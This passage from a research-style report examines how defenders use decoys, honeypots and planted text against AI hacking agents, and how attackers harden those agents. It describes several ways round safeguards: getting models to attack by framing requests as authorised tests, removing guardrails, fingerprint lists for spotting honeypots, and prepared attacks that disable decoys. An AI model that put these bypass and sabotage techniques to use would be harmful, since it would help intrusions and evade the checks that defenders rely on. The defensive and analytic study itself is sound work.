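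Retaliation is the other major concern. When US authorities disrupted a network used by Flax Typhoon, a hacking group based in China, the group flooded the FBI and its partners with traffic. According to Raghavan and colleagues, the hackers gave up only when they realised they were attacking the FBI. A freight company couldn't count on hackers backing off in the same way. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* warns that even operations against criminals could lead hostile states that work with those criminals to escalate their attacks.

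The memorandum responds to some of these concerns by requiring government control and coordination between agencies. This makes accidental conflict less likely than if each company acted alone, but it loses much of the speed that makes private action attractive. *Partners or Provocateurs?* (Seymour and Wales, 2025) provides a framework for weighing the risks and benefits of different forms of private involvement.

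Other governments may object even to supervised hacking by companies. Roussey (2026), in *A French Perspective on the Trump Administration's New Plan for Cyber Operations*, argues that private hack-back is unacceptable to France and that other countries shouldn't allow it. France has held this position since at least 2018, when it launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, whose supporters are asked to prevent companies from hacking back for their own purposes. The United States endorsed the Call in 2021.

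### Laws outside the United States

The argument that the attacker ran the code may be weaker under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990. The Act's basic offence applies to anyone who causes a computer to perform any function with intent to gain, or enable, access that they know is unauthorised. The freight company's server performs a function when it sends the booby-trapped file, so a prosecutor might not need to show that the company operated the attacker's machine. The offence carries up to two years in prison.

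A second British offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison, covers unauthorised acts done with intent to impair a computer or program, or with recklessness about whether they will. It includes causing someone else to do the act, and the impairment can be temporary, which could make refusal triggers riskier in Britain than in America. The defender could argue that an attacker who requests a reply consents to receiving it. But in *DPP v Lennon* (2006), where a teenager had sent his former employer millions of emails, the High Court held that an owner's implied consent to receive email doesn't extend to messages sent to disrupt the system. No British court seems to have applied this to text that stops an AI agent.

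The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest in 2001, requires its members to criminalise intentional access to a computer "without right". Its members include the United States, the UK, Japan and most EU countries. The Convention has no specific rule on hack-back, and its explanatory report accepts that consent, self-defence or necessity may justify conduct that would otherwise be an offence. A member could therefore probably permit narrow counterstrikes, but its permission wouldn't protect a company from prosecution in another country if the computer it accessed was there.

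EU Directive 2013/40 sets minimum rules for member states' laws against illegal access and interference with systems or data. Its access offence requires the offender to get past a security measure. A defender could argue that an agent that runs whatever it downloads has no such measure. But member states can adopt stricter laws, and the Directive's interference offences don't require getting past a security measure, so shutting down the attacker's control panel would still be legally risky.

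Japan passed laws on active cyber defence in May 2025 that allow the police and the Self-Defense Forces to enter and disable servers used in serious attacks. An independent commission must normally approve an operation in advance. Companies that run essential infrastructure must report incidents and may share communications data with the government, but the laws don't authorise them to strike back. Japan's Penal Code also makes it a crime to create or supply, without justification, a program that makes someone's computer act against their intentions. A company in Japan that planted a booby-trapped backup would have to convince a court that catching a hacker was sufficient justification.

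## How attackers harden their agents against deception

An attacker who expects decoys can prepare an agent for them by choosing its model, harness and instructions, and how closely to supervise it. Each of these choices weakens some defences but not others.

| What the attacker does | Defences it weakens most | Defences it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a model trained to resist injection | Planted instructions | False evidence |
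| Filters and shortens tool output | Hidden text, known payloads, floods of text | Believable bait |
| Runs commands in a sandbox without secrets | Counterstrikes | Fake passwords, fake data, shadow copies |
| Removes the model's guardrails | Refusal triggers | Planted instructions, false evidence |
| Tells the agent how to recognise decoys | Decoys with published fingerprints | New or unusual decoys |
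| Cross-checks evidence | Bait that leads nowhere | Decoys that stay consistent |
| Has a person review the agent's work | Planted instructions, endless loops | Convincing decoys |

### Models that resist planted instructions

OpenAI uses an automated attacker that writes prompt injections to train its models to ignore malicious instructions while still finishing legitimate tasks. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in OpenAI's own tests, up from 96.23%, so the share that succeeded fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. In another test, agents found a message board containing instructions to disclose private information, among other things. Astra never followed them, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 52% of the time.

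Both models did worse on an outside test. The security firm Gray Swan used 1,810 injections to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would work, which was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark. OpenAI and Anthropic both present these results as improvements, not as a solution. OpenAI calls one internal test saturated because Astra passes it 99.99% of the time, but the outside result shows that a model can pass such a test and still be vulnerable.

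Results also depend on the number of attempts and the setting. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong injection worked on that model 4.7% of the time, and the figure rose to 33.6% with ten attempts. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts worked on its successor, Opus 4.6, in a restricted coding environment. When Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the figure rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

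A defender can't count on 200 attempts, because an agent that recognises one injection may become suspicious of the whole server. But these tests may overstate how well a hacking agent would resist. Gray Swan's injections try to make an agent do things like steal data or move money without permission, so the instructions look wrong. A Mantis payload proposes the next step of a break-in, and an agent whose job is to break in has less reason to distrust that.

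Many attackers also use other models. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a leaderboard from May, shows injections succeeding 10.7% of the time against Opus 4.6, 16.6% against Kimi K2.5, 27.2% against GPT-5.3-Codex, 27.8% against GLM-5 and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, injections succeeded about as often against the two Chinese models, Kimi and GLM, as against the three American ones. The leaderboard doesn't cover the DeepSeek Flash models that many ARTEX users chose.

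An attacker who wants the resistance of a model like Astra has to accept monitoring by its provider. OpenAI, for example, monitors Astra whenever outside customers use it with tools. Running a downloaded model avoids that monitoring, but the attacker depends on whatever resistance the model's developer built in.

### Filters, time limits and guardrails

A harness can filter out planted text before the model reads it. This works well against payloads that the filter's author has already seen, but useful text and planted text often look alike. A harness that deleted comments from web pages would block Mantis's hidden payloads, but the agent attacking the freight company would also miss the comment that led it to the old backups.

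A simpler defense is to cut long tool output. For *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues read the source code of about twenty harnesses and found that every one does this, each in its own way. Many also limit how long a command can run. These ordinary features reduce the effect of decoys that flood a model with text or hold a connection open, but an agent can still return to the same decoy with a new command.

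Better tools can also keep an agent from getting stuck on a decoy, without making it more suspicious. Cordeiro and colleagues ran PentestGPT against honeypots that imitate industrial equipment and respond only to correctly formed messages. PentestGPT often used general-purpose network tools that opened a connection and waited for a reply that never came. The test also included honeypots that imitated ordinary servers. Of the 1,008 honeypots in total, PentestGPT stalled without a verdict on 511 and invented findings about 115. With one model, its runs averaged 148 minutes. The researchers' own agent, Rouxii, had a suitable probe for each service. Even without any warning about decoys, it reached a verdict on every honeypot and took about five minutes per run.

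The two remaining technical changes have narrower effects. A sandbox limits what a counterstrike can reach but doesn't prevent the agent from being deceived, and removing a model's guardrails mainly defeats refusal triggers. Attackers may not need to remove guardrails just to get a model to hack. Cordeiro and colleagues report that their three open models declined openly offensive requests but carried out attacks when the prompt described an authorised test. A model given that description might still refuse when it reads planted text about biological weapons.

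### Why 13 planted texts failed

For comparison with AgentSnare, Wang and colleagues tested 13 fixed pieces of deception adapted from earlier work, mainly CHeaT and Mantis. These included a claim that the machine had no vulnerabilities, a false software version, a long list of irrelevant flaws and an order to report that nothing was wrong. The researchers deployed all 13 together before each attack.

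The four attacking models exploited 29 of the 60 model–task pairings, the same number as without a defence. Each model's own total was also unchanged. Eight of the 13 items led to no action that the researchers could trace to them, and the other five cost an agent only one or two extra actions. The agents' records suggested three reasons:

- Six items didn't fit what the agent was trying to do at the time. An agent that was already investigating one flaw ignored claims about others, along with instructions to run a remote script.
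- Five were cheap to check. One claimed that the machine had a user named "LLM" with a weak password, and was meant to start a long round of password guessing. The agent looked at the list of users, found no such account and moved on.
- Two competed with better evidence. They used special characters to disguise text, but the agent worked out what the text meant and continued with an exploit it had already verified.

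This is strong evidence that scattering false clues around a website won't stop a capable agent, but it isn't a full test of the earlier systems. The researchers moved much of CHeaT's material into web page comments and left out the decoy break-in that normally comes before Mantis's instructions.

The scoring was also coarse. A pairing counted as exploited if any of three runs succeeded, so a defence that stopped two of them would have appeared useless. Wang and colleagues had an interest in showing that fixed deception fails, since AgentSnare is their alternative. Tracebit, which has the opposite interest, got much better results from its nine traps. Several traps made the agent do substantial work, and an agent exploring a cloud account probably has to look at more of what it finds than one attacking a single web page.

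Items that agents check can still be useful as alarms, since trying a honeytoken is what sets it off.

### Giving the agent a list of fingerprints

An attacker can also tell the agent what decoys look like. In September 2026, Cordeiro and colleagues published an experiment with two versions of Rouxii. Both used the same models, probes and procedure, but one version's prompt explained the known fingerprints of honeypots and gave a rule for classifying them. The researchers ran DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 on 11 arrangements of real and fake services, 12 times each. The experiment produced 1,544 reports, including those from comparison runs of PentestGPT and HackingBuddyGPT.

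The list raised correct identifications from 189 of 1,008 honeypots (19%) to 979 (97%). The change varied greatly by type of service.

| Service | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| SSH honeypots identified | 98 of 144 (68%) | 141 of 144 (98%) |
| Web honeypots identified | 82 of 216 (38%) | 215 of 216 (over 99%) |
| Industrial honeypots identified | 9 of 648 (1%) | 623 of 648 (96%) |
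| Real SSH servers called honeypots | 7 of 142 (5%) | 1 of 142 (0.7%) |

The probes returned at least one relevant signal in more than 99% of cases with either prompt. The models without the list therefore usually received the evidence but did not recognize it as a sign of a honeypot. Gemma, for example, identified every SSH honeypot without help but none of the others.

The 97% figure measures how well a model can apply a list that covers exactly the honeypots in the test, not how well the same agent would recognise a decoy missing from the list. The test also included no real industrial devices, so an agent that called every industrial service a honeypot would have got a perfect score on those services. The low false-alarm rate therefore applies only to SSH.

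An intruder may still be detected even if it recognises a honeypot. Rouxii scanned the honeypots and tried logging in to some of them before judging whether they were real. On a private network, that contact should already have set off an alarm.

An agent can also attack a decoy after identifying it. Cordeiro and colleagues found flaws in common honeypots and gave Rouxii prepared attacks on them, which could disable one honeypot and make another display false data. Of the decoys that reached this stage, Rouxii chose to attack 72% without the list and 99% with it. The researchers offered the attacks as an option, so this doesn't show that agents would think of sabotage themselves. They informed the honeypots' developers before publishing, and Cowrie's developers have written fixes for its flaws. An owner should still check regularly that a decoy responds properly, because a disabled one may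 still appear to be running.

### Rouxii against AgentSnare

Wang and colleagues tested Rouxii, running on GPT-5.4, against AgentSnare. Rouxii exploited three of 15 applications with no defence, one with the HoneyLLMd honeypot and none with AgentSnare. Three successes are too few to establish much. Even if AgentSnare had no effect, three successes distributed at random among 30 attempts, 15 with AgentSnare and 15 with no defence, would all be in the undefended group about 11% of the time.

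The agent's use of its time is better evidence. Rouxii sent 39.6% of its commands to the fake computer, compared with 37.7% for an ordinary agent running on the same model, so looking for honeypots didn't help it get away. It may have become more careful about what it reported, because 77.6% of its success claims rested on decoy evidence, compared with 96.5% for the ordinary agent. But the two agents had different harnesses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of suspicion.

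The two studies' results are compatible because Rouxii's list describes the fixed behaviour of widely used honeypots, while AgentSnare writes new files for each attack and keeps them consistent. An attacker with the list can avoid a standard copy of Cowrie but would need some other way to recognise AgentSnare.

### The cost of suspicion

Suspicion helps an attacker only if the agent can tell decoys from real machines. Suppose a network has $D$ decoys and $R$ real machines, and the agent avoids everything it considers fake. If it recognises a share $s$ of the decoys and mistakes a share $f$ of the real machines for decoys, the share of decoys among its remaining targets is

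$$\frac{D(1-s)}{D(1-s)+R(1-f)}$$

With 50 of each and Rouxii's results for SSH, this share is about 25% without the list and 2% with it. The agent would wrongly avoid two or three real machines without the list and probably none with it. PentestGPT, which is less accurate, called a real SSH server a honeypot in 19 of the 101 cases where it reached a verdict, so it would avoid about nine real machines on the same network.

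This may explain why warnings sometimes hurt attackers. The Tularosa participants and Tracebit's agents learned that deception was possible but not how to recognise it. A general warning can make an attacker avoid or recheck real targets, whereas the targets ruled out by a good list are mostly fake.

Even a good list can make a model needlessly cautious. Cordeiro and colleagues asked their models for a next step, then asked again after mentioning that honeypots were present. When the models had first proposed attacking a target, the reminder made them switch to avoiding it 23% of the time without the list and 40% with it. Those targets included real services as well as honeypots, so some of the extra caution may have been unnecessary.

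A defender can exploit this caution by making real systems look fake, as Tracebit did with its false penetration-test report. The freight company could copy a published honeypot fingerprint onto its real database server. An agent that relied on such fingerprints might then leave the server alone. The trick would fail against an agent that attacks decoys, as Rouxii does. Nobody seems to have tested the trick on AI attackers.

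### Putting a person back in charge

A person reading an agent's raw output should notice if a server sends a message congratulating the intruder, or if the agent has opened the same three files eight times. People are much less reliable at recognising convincing decoys, and even crude decoys fooled the professionals in the Tularosa study.

Review also reduces the speed and scale that make agents attractive to criminals. The ARTEX operator who attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days averaged about 18 a day. Reviewing each attack for half an hour would take nine hours a day. An attack that waited overnight for approval would also give the defender until morning to respond to an alarm.

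An operator could save time by reviewing only what the agent flags as suspicious, but this works only when the agent notices the deception. In *Say Shibboleth*'s injection test, agents often warned their operators, and one recommended recording the server as "an intentional trap". In Roh and colleagues' tests, however, ARTEX accepted planted secrets far more often than it questioned them.

### Whether false evidence will outlast planted instructions

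Defenders often argue that false evidence will keep working after models learn to ignore planted instructions, because an agent has to believe its surroundings to get anything done. Several tests support this. ARTEX resisted NebuSec's direct injections but ran hostile code hidden in ordinary-looking files. In *Say Shibboleth*, agents did not reveal their model's true name in response to a published injection, but nearly always entered it in a form that required it.

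Pasquini and colleagues think that improving the injection would eventually turn it into something like a request from the service itself, which the agent has to answer to reach its goal and which contains no instruction addressed to a model. If they are right, defenders who keep refining planted instructions will end up with something closer to false evidence.

But most of AgentSnare's 13 planted items were also false evidence, and they failed just as completely as the instructions did. An agent has to rely on its surroundings in general, but it doesn't have to believe any particular file. It can treat each one as a guess and check it. If a clue has probability $q$ of being false and believing it would waste $W$ steps, a check that costs $c$ steps and reliably exposes false clues is worthwhile when

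$$c < qW$$

An agent can test a password in one step. If relying on a fake one would waste 20 steps, the agent should test any password that has more than a 5% chance of being fake. It doesn't need to be more suspicious than that, as long as it tests passwords before doing much work that depends on them.

The argument is more convincing for decoys that pass the check. On AgentSnare's fake computer, the login works and the files are consistent with one another, so a successful login is weak evidence that the machine is real. In the Gingerbread House, the agent's exploit works, but on a copy. The agent would have to do much more work to discover the deception, and everything it learned from the copy would support the wrong conclusion.

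An agent could still look for evidence outside the decoy. In 20 of the 60 runs in *Say Shibboleth*'s injection experiment, agents looked up the server's network name and found that it contained the word "trap". The name was a mistake in the lab's setup and easy to correct, but it shows that a decoy's owner has to control more than the decoy's replies. An attacker might also compare what a server sends to clients at two addresses, or check stolen customer names against public records. These checks take time, and connecting from a second address may set off another alarm.

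A model can also check what it sees against its general knowledge. Without a list of signs to look for, some models noticed a login that accepted nonsense passwords, a device that gave the same answer to every request, and a web page last modified in 1993. Better models will probably notice more of these inconsistencies. False evidence therefore seems likely to keep working longer than planted instructions where it is hard to check, but bait that an agent can disprove in one step may already no longer be much of an obstacle.

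### When traps become public

Pasquini and colleagues call deception a "depreciating asset" because each use of a technique makes it more widely known. The code for Mantis, CHeaT, Rouxii and Shibboleth is public, as are papers explaining how the traps work. Developers train new models on large amounts of public text, so later models may learn to recognise these traps without anyone intending it.

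There are signs that this has already happened with older honeypots. Without the list, Rouxii's models did far better on SSH honeypots, which people have discussed online for years, than on obscure industrial ones. Qwen, running in PentestGPT, wrote that a silent service "matches known decoy fingerprint", although nobody had given it a fingerprint to match. But the SSH honeypots also accepted nonsense passwords, which would look strange even to a model that had never read about these honeypots. Rouxii's experiment also can't show whether the models didn't know the industrial fingerprints or just failed to apply them, because the list would have fixed both problems.

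An attacker can add a published fingerprint to a prompt in minutes, without waiting for a new model. Defenders can respond by changing their decoys, and *Say Shibboleth*'s automated design process could make it practical to do so regularly. But attackers can also use the paper's public code to generate traps and practise against them.

Changing decoys matters most for owners who install a standard honeypot and leave it alone. Many of the SSH honeypots that Vetterl and Clayton found were years out of date, and an agent with a current list would probably recognise decoys that old. The freight company would do better to use a few decoys that resemble its own systems and never describe them in public. An attacker could still discover one during a break-in and share its fingerprint, but by then the decoy should have set off an alarm.

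## Game-theoretic models of decoys and automated attackers

Game theory mathematically describes situations in which each side's best move depends on what the other does, as when attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. A game-theoretic model specifies the players, their possible moves, what each player knows when moving, and what each gains or loses. Its solution is usually an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) reviews 24 articles that apply such models to defensive deception, all of which assume human attackers or simple programs.

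### How valuable a honeypot should look

In a leader–follower (Stackelberg) game, the leader moves first and the follower sees that move before responding. Security models usually make the defender the leader, because an attacker can study a network before choosing a target.

*Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Honeypot Selection in Computer Networks* (Píbil, Lisý and colleagues, 2012) describes a game in which the defender moves first. The defender has several real servers, some more valuable than others, and adds a fixed number of honeypots, choosing how valuable each one looks. The attacker knows how many honeypots there are and sees the apparent value of every machine, but doesn't know which machines are fake. The attacker then picks one machine and gains its value if it's real, or nothing if it's a honeypot. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that the defender loses whatever the attacker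 gains, so the defender does equally well whether or not the attacker knows the defender's randomised strategy in advance.

Suppose the freight company has one real server, equally likely to be worth 1 or 2, and one honeypot. The table shows the attacker's average gain.

| Honeypot's apparent value | Attacker who allows for the disguise | Attacker who always picks the highest value |
|---|---|---|
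| Always 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Same as the real server | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the honeypot always looks like a 2, a careful attacker who sees a 1 and a 2 knows that the 1 is real. If the honeypot matches the real server, the attacker can only guess. The defender cannot hold a careful attacker below 0.75 with any strategy, but a honeypot that always looks like a 2 works better against a careless attacker.

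Píbil and colleagues solved larger cases with five real servers, four levels of value and up to five honeypots. The best strategy was to choose the honeypots' apparent values at random but hardly ever use the lowest level, because a careful attacker has no reason to attack a machine that looks worth so little. For example, if three machines appear to be worth 5, 4 and 3 and one is a honeypot, an attacker who picks at random gains at least (4 + 3)/3, or about 2.3, on average, so a honeypot that looked like a 1 would attract nobody. Making every honeypot look as valuable as possible also worked poorly, because adding more honeypots after the first then brought almost no benefit.

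In a second version, the attacker can run three imperfect tests before attacking. Each test correctly identifies a real server 90% of the time and a honeypot 70% of the time. The defender's best strategy is then to make more of the honeypots look like the most valuable servers. These solutions are hard to compute for large networks because the problem grows exponentially with the number of machines. The model also treats an attack as a single step, whereas Durkota, Lisý and colleagues use a leader–follower model that represents longer attacks as graphs of possible steps.

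### Why decoys and real machines end up looking alike

In a signalling game, one player knows something that the other can only infer from the first player's actions. In *A game theoretic investigation of deception in network security*, Carroll and Grosu (2011) model a signalling game in which the defender knows whether a machine is real or a honeypot and can make either kind look like the other. The attacker decides what to do based only on the machine's appearance.

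Pawlick and colleagues explain that this game has no equilibrium in which a machine's appearance always reveals whether it is a honeypot. If honeypots looked like honeypots, attackers would avoid them, and the defender would do better by disguising them. In some equilibria, real machines and honeypots look the same, so the attacker learns nothing from how a machine looks. In others, the attacker learns something but can't be certain.

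These results assume that disguising a system takes no resources. In a later model by Çeker and colleagues, which the survey also covers, disguise does take resources, and leaving systems undisguised is sometimes an equilibrium. The later assumption seems realistic for honeypots, because a convincing company database takes much more work to build than an empty server.

Attackers can also test a machine instead of relying on its appearance. *Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security using Signaling Games* (2017) adds a detector that sometimes makes mistakes. The detector always helps the attacker, but it sometimes helps the defender too. The defender could benefit if false alarms make the attacker leave real machines alone. Both sides couldn't benefit in a zero-sum game, where anything that helps one side hurts the other.

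### When an attack is worth trying

If a machine's appearance tells the attacker nothing, the attacker has to go by how common decoys are. Let $q$ be the chance that a host is a decoy, $v$ the attacker's gain from a real host and $c$ the loss from attacking a decoy. The average result of an attack is $(1-q)v-qc$, so attacking is worthwhile when

$$q<\frac{v}{v+c}$$

The same reasoning applies to an agent deciding whether to try a suspicious password. With $v=10$ and $c=5$, the threshold is $10/15$, or about 0.67. If automation cuts the loss $c$ to 0.5, the threshold rises to $10/10.5$, or about 0.95.

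The change looks larger when counted in decoys. Rearranging the formula shows that attacks stop being worthwhile only when there are more than $v/c$ decoys for each real host. A company with five real hosts would need more than 10 decoys to deter the first attacker and more than 100 to deter the second. Cheap automated attempts therefore make decoys much less useful as a deterrent, although an undeterred attacker is also more likely to set off an alarm.

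The company could also raise the attacker's estimate of $q$ by making real machines look fake, as *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots* proposes. But at a threshold of 0.95, an agent would leave only if it were almost certain that the machine was fake.

The loss $c$ includes both the model's bill and what the operator loses by getting caught. The loss from getting caught may be small if the operator can start a new container and large if a decoy reveals a technique the operator had kept secret. Defenders can do little about the price of tokens, but they can increase the loss from contact with a decoy by responding to it quickly.

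### What a list of fingerprints changes

Now suppose the attacker has a detector. The network has five real hosts and five decoys, and the attacker ignores any host that the detector flags as fake. In the experiment with Rouxii, the agent recognised 19% of honeypots without a list of fingerprints and 97% with one. If it never flags a real host by mistake, the chance that an unflagged host is real is

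$$\frac{5}{5+5(1-0.19)}\approx 0.55 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{5}{5+5(1-0.97)}\approx 0.97$$

for the unaware and aware agents respectively. Including the false alarms that Rouxii raised on real SSH servers would barely change either figure.

With $v=10$ and $c=5$, both agents should attack unflagged hosts, but the list raises the average gain per attack from about 3.3 to 9.6. Without any detector, the average gain would be 2.5.

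The list also makes deterrence impractical. To deter an attack on five real hosts, the company needs more than ten decoys that the detector misses. That takes 13 decoys against the unaware agent and well over 300 against the aware one. Changing a few decoys so they no longer match the list would be much cheaper than adding hundreds that do.

A test still has to take less effort than it saves. *Thwarting Cyber-Attack Reconnaissance* gives the example of an attacker who takes one minute to find a machine and five to break in. If 80% of machines would fail the test, testing saves time only when it takes less than 3.2 minutes.

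### When the players see different games

The attackers in these models know that decoys exist and roughly how common they are, but real attackers may not. *Resisting Multiple Advanced Persistent Threats via Hypergame-Theoretic Defensive Deception* points out that in a deceptive setting, the players may have different beliefs about the game. A *hypergame* gives each player a separate view of the game, which may leave out some of the other player's moves. Each player then makes the best choice within that view. Ferguson-Walter, Fugate and colleagues (2019) apply hypergames to decoys in *Game Theory for Adaptive Defensive Cyber Deception*.

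The central result is that a sensible move in the game an attacker perceives can be a losing move in the real one. Suppose the freight company has two real hosts and eight decoys, again with $v=10$ and $c=5$. An attacker who doesn't know about the decoys expects to gain 10 from each attack. The true average is

$$0.2\times 10-0.8\times 5=-2$$

An informed attacker would leave because 0.8 is above the threshold of 0.67, but an uninformed one would attack and usually hit a decoy. A company that wants early warning may therefore prefer attackers who don't know about its decoys, while one that mainly wants to avoid attacks may prefer to advertise them.

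False beliefs can also lead agents to leave real targets alone. Tracebit's fake penetration-test report had this effect on some agents, but not on Astra. Astra was probably treating the interaction as a different game, in which the defender might have written the report to mislead it.

The main difficulty with hypergames is that the defender has to know what the attacker believes. Testing copies of the attacker's model beforehand could help, but the operator's private instructions might still change what the attacker believes.

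### An agent that weighs the odds

Xie and colleagues built an attacking agent that first rejects any host its detector rates as more likely fake than real. It gives each remaining host a score

$$bV-(1-b)P$$

where $b$ is a detector's estimate that the host is real, $V$ is the severity of the host's known flaw on a scale from 0 to 1, and $P$ is the penalty for entering a honeypot. The score is positive when the estimated chance of a decoy, $1-b$, is below $V/(V+P)$, which has the same form as the attack threshold. The researchers set $P$ to 0.438, which puts this limit at about 70% for the most severe kind of flaw. The screening limit of 50% is stricter, so for serious flaws the score mainly determines which host the agent attacks first. The agent also subtracts a growing penalty for money it has already spent on a host, which encourages it to move on.

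The test network had 12 vulnerable machines and 8 honeypots. The agent ran on OpenAI's o3-mini, with a model budget of \$1 to \$5. After breaking into a host, it checked again whether the host was real. The researchers compared this agent with one that chose hosts at random and one that divided its budget equally, and ran each setup three times.

At \$1, all three agents did equally badly. At \$5, the full method broke into real machines 11 times over three runs, compared with nine for equal division and seven for random choice. The model could exploit only four of the machines, so the maximum over three runs was 12. The full method's advantage is plausible but uncertain with so few runs.

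In tests at \$5 that removed parts of the method, knowing when to give up on an unproductive host mattered far more than recognising decoys in advance. Without the first honeypot detector, the agent still broke into ten machines, although it wasted about three times as much money on honeypots. Without the penalty for past spending, it broke into only one.

The check after break-in identified every honeypot, but the test setup made this easy. The check tried to send data from each machine to an outside computer, and the researchers had set up the real machines to allow this and the honeypots to block it. Many companies also restrict outgoing traffic from real servers, so an agent using this check could mistake a real server for a honeypot and abandon it. Defenders could encourage this mistake by restricting outgoing traffic on all their machines.

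The agent is probably also more cautious than a criminal would be. $P$ comes from the average amount, in dollars, that a simpler agent wasted on a honeypot, while $V$ is a severity rating. Subtracting one from the other treats the worst possible flaw as worth about \$1. If a real machine were worth \$100 to the attacker, the threshold would be

$$\frac{100}{100+0.438}\approx 99.6\%$$

and the agent should try nearly everything it can afford to, including most of the hosts that its screening rejects.

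### Giving automated attackers false successes

Some automated attackers send many variations of the same attack instead of choosing among hosts, and use a second model, the *judge*, to pick out the ones that worked. In *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, Soosahabi and Namsani (2026) model attacks of this kind that try to make an AI system produce something forbidden. They calculate probabilities for a fixed defence and don't look for an equilibrium.

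An ordinary defence refuses when it detects an attack. A refusal is easy to recognise, so the judge can discard it and the attacker can try again. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of getting past the defence and the judge notices it, then the chance of at least one success in $N$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p=1\%$, this probability is about 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500. As attempts increase, it approaches certainty however good the defence is, unless $p$ is zero.

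Soosahabi and Namsani propose replacing the refusal with a harmless reply that looks like a success. Let $r$ be the probability that an attempt produces such a reply and the judge accepts it. If a person checks only one of the results that the judge accepts, the attacker's chance of success stays below

$$\frac{p}{p+r}$$

even with unlimited attempts. With $p=1\%$ and $r=50\%$, the limit is about 2%. The attacker can raise it by checking more results. The limit for $K$ checks is

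$$1-\left(\frac{r}{p+r}\right)^K$$

which comes to about 18% for ten checks and 86% for 100. Misdirection therefore works by making people do the work that the attacker had automated. A stricter judge would accept fewer false successes, but it would probably also reject some real ones.

The researchers' version writes a cooperative opening, adds harmless text based on a shuffled copy of the attacker's request, and ends with a follow-up question. They tested it on two models with 50 harmful goals each. The attack program GPTFuzz succeeded in 20 of 100 runs against refusals and one of 100 against misdirection. Another program, PAIR, fell from ten successes to none. Much of the drop came from the programs stopping early after accepting a misleading reply as a success, which GPTFuzz did in 86 runs and PAIR in 90. An attacker could make the programs continue after their first apparent success,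 but someone would then have to check more results.

*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an equilibrium model. When the defender misleads the attacker about how well its attacks perform, the attacker loses the advantage of combining many skills.

These results don't transfer directly to network decoys. Soosahabi and Namsani exclude attacks whose success the attacker can easily check, and an agent that steals a password can try it. Their model fits better when the stolen item is hard to test, such as a list of customers or a secret that the agent only has to report. AgentSnare's results are consistent with this, since most of the successes agents claimed there were based on evidence from the decoy.

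### How well AI agents fit the assumptions

Most of these models assume that attackers choose a *best response*, the move with the highest expected gain given what they know. Horizon3 found that AI models usually attack traps they have identified. This may still fit the assumption, because Horizon3's questionnaire had no penalty for hitting a trap.

*Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) also found that biases moved language models' choices away from those that game theory predicts. In addition, the operator bears the consequences of failure, not the agent, so the agent will take them into account only if its training, instructions or harness makes it do so. Xie and colleagues' agent had an explicit rule for this, and it performed very badly without the part that discouraged overspending.

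People don't fit the assumption perfectly either. *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* criticises game theory for leaving out attackers' emotions and mental shortcuts. It proposes that attackers engage when their belief in a target exceeds their scepticism, adjusted for their experience and the quality of the deception. The model has not yet been tested in experiments.

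If an agent attacks whatever looks most valuable, the freight company should use the conspicuous honeypot from the first example, which cuts the agent's average gain to 0.50. Against that honeypot, though, a more careful agent would gain 1.00. A honeypot that matches the real server holds either agent's average gain to 0.75. A defender who can test likely attackers beforehand could reasonably risk the conspicuous honeypot, but one who can't should prefer the matching one.

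Many calculations also treat attackers as independent, which is doubtful when they are copies of one model. Suppose ten copies attack and a decoy stops each with a probability of 90%. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%$$

If ten copies of an attacking agent each have a 10% chance of getting past a decoy, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 65%. If all ten always behave identically, that chance is only 10%, but then all ten get through together. The average number of successes is one in both cases. Similar attackers are therefore better for a company with a single secret to protect, and worse for a supplier that installs the same decoy at hundreds of companies, where it could fail at all of them at once. Real copies fall in between, since their results vary from run to run.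 *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) considers several simultaneous attackers, but they differ in their aims, which is almost the opposite of the problem of attackers that behave alike.

The threshold also describes a single attack, while an agent usually attacks one host after another. Suppose an agent attacks five real hosts and five decoys in random order, and the company cuts it off the first time it hits a decoy. Each real host has a one in six chance of coming before all five decoys, so the average number of real hosts the agent compromises is

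$$5\times\frac{1}{6}\approx 0.83$$

Without the cut-off, it would eventually compromise all five. Five decoys can't deter an agent that loses almost nothing by trying, but they can prevent most of the damage if the response is automatic. The benefit shrinks if the agent can return from a new address and remembers which hosts were fake.

Both sides can also learn over many attacks. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025) models players who adjust to each other's past behaviour, and studies when their strategies converge. This model may fit defenders and human attackers who change gradually, but it probably fits AI agents less well, because their operator can update every copy at once.
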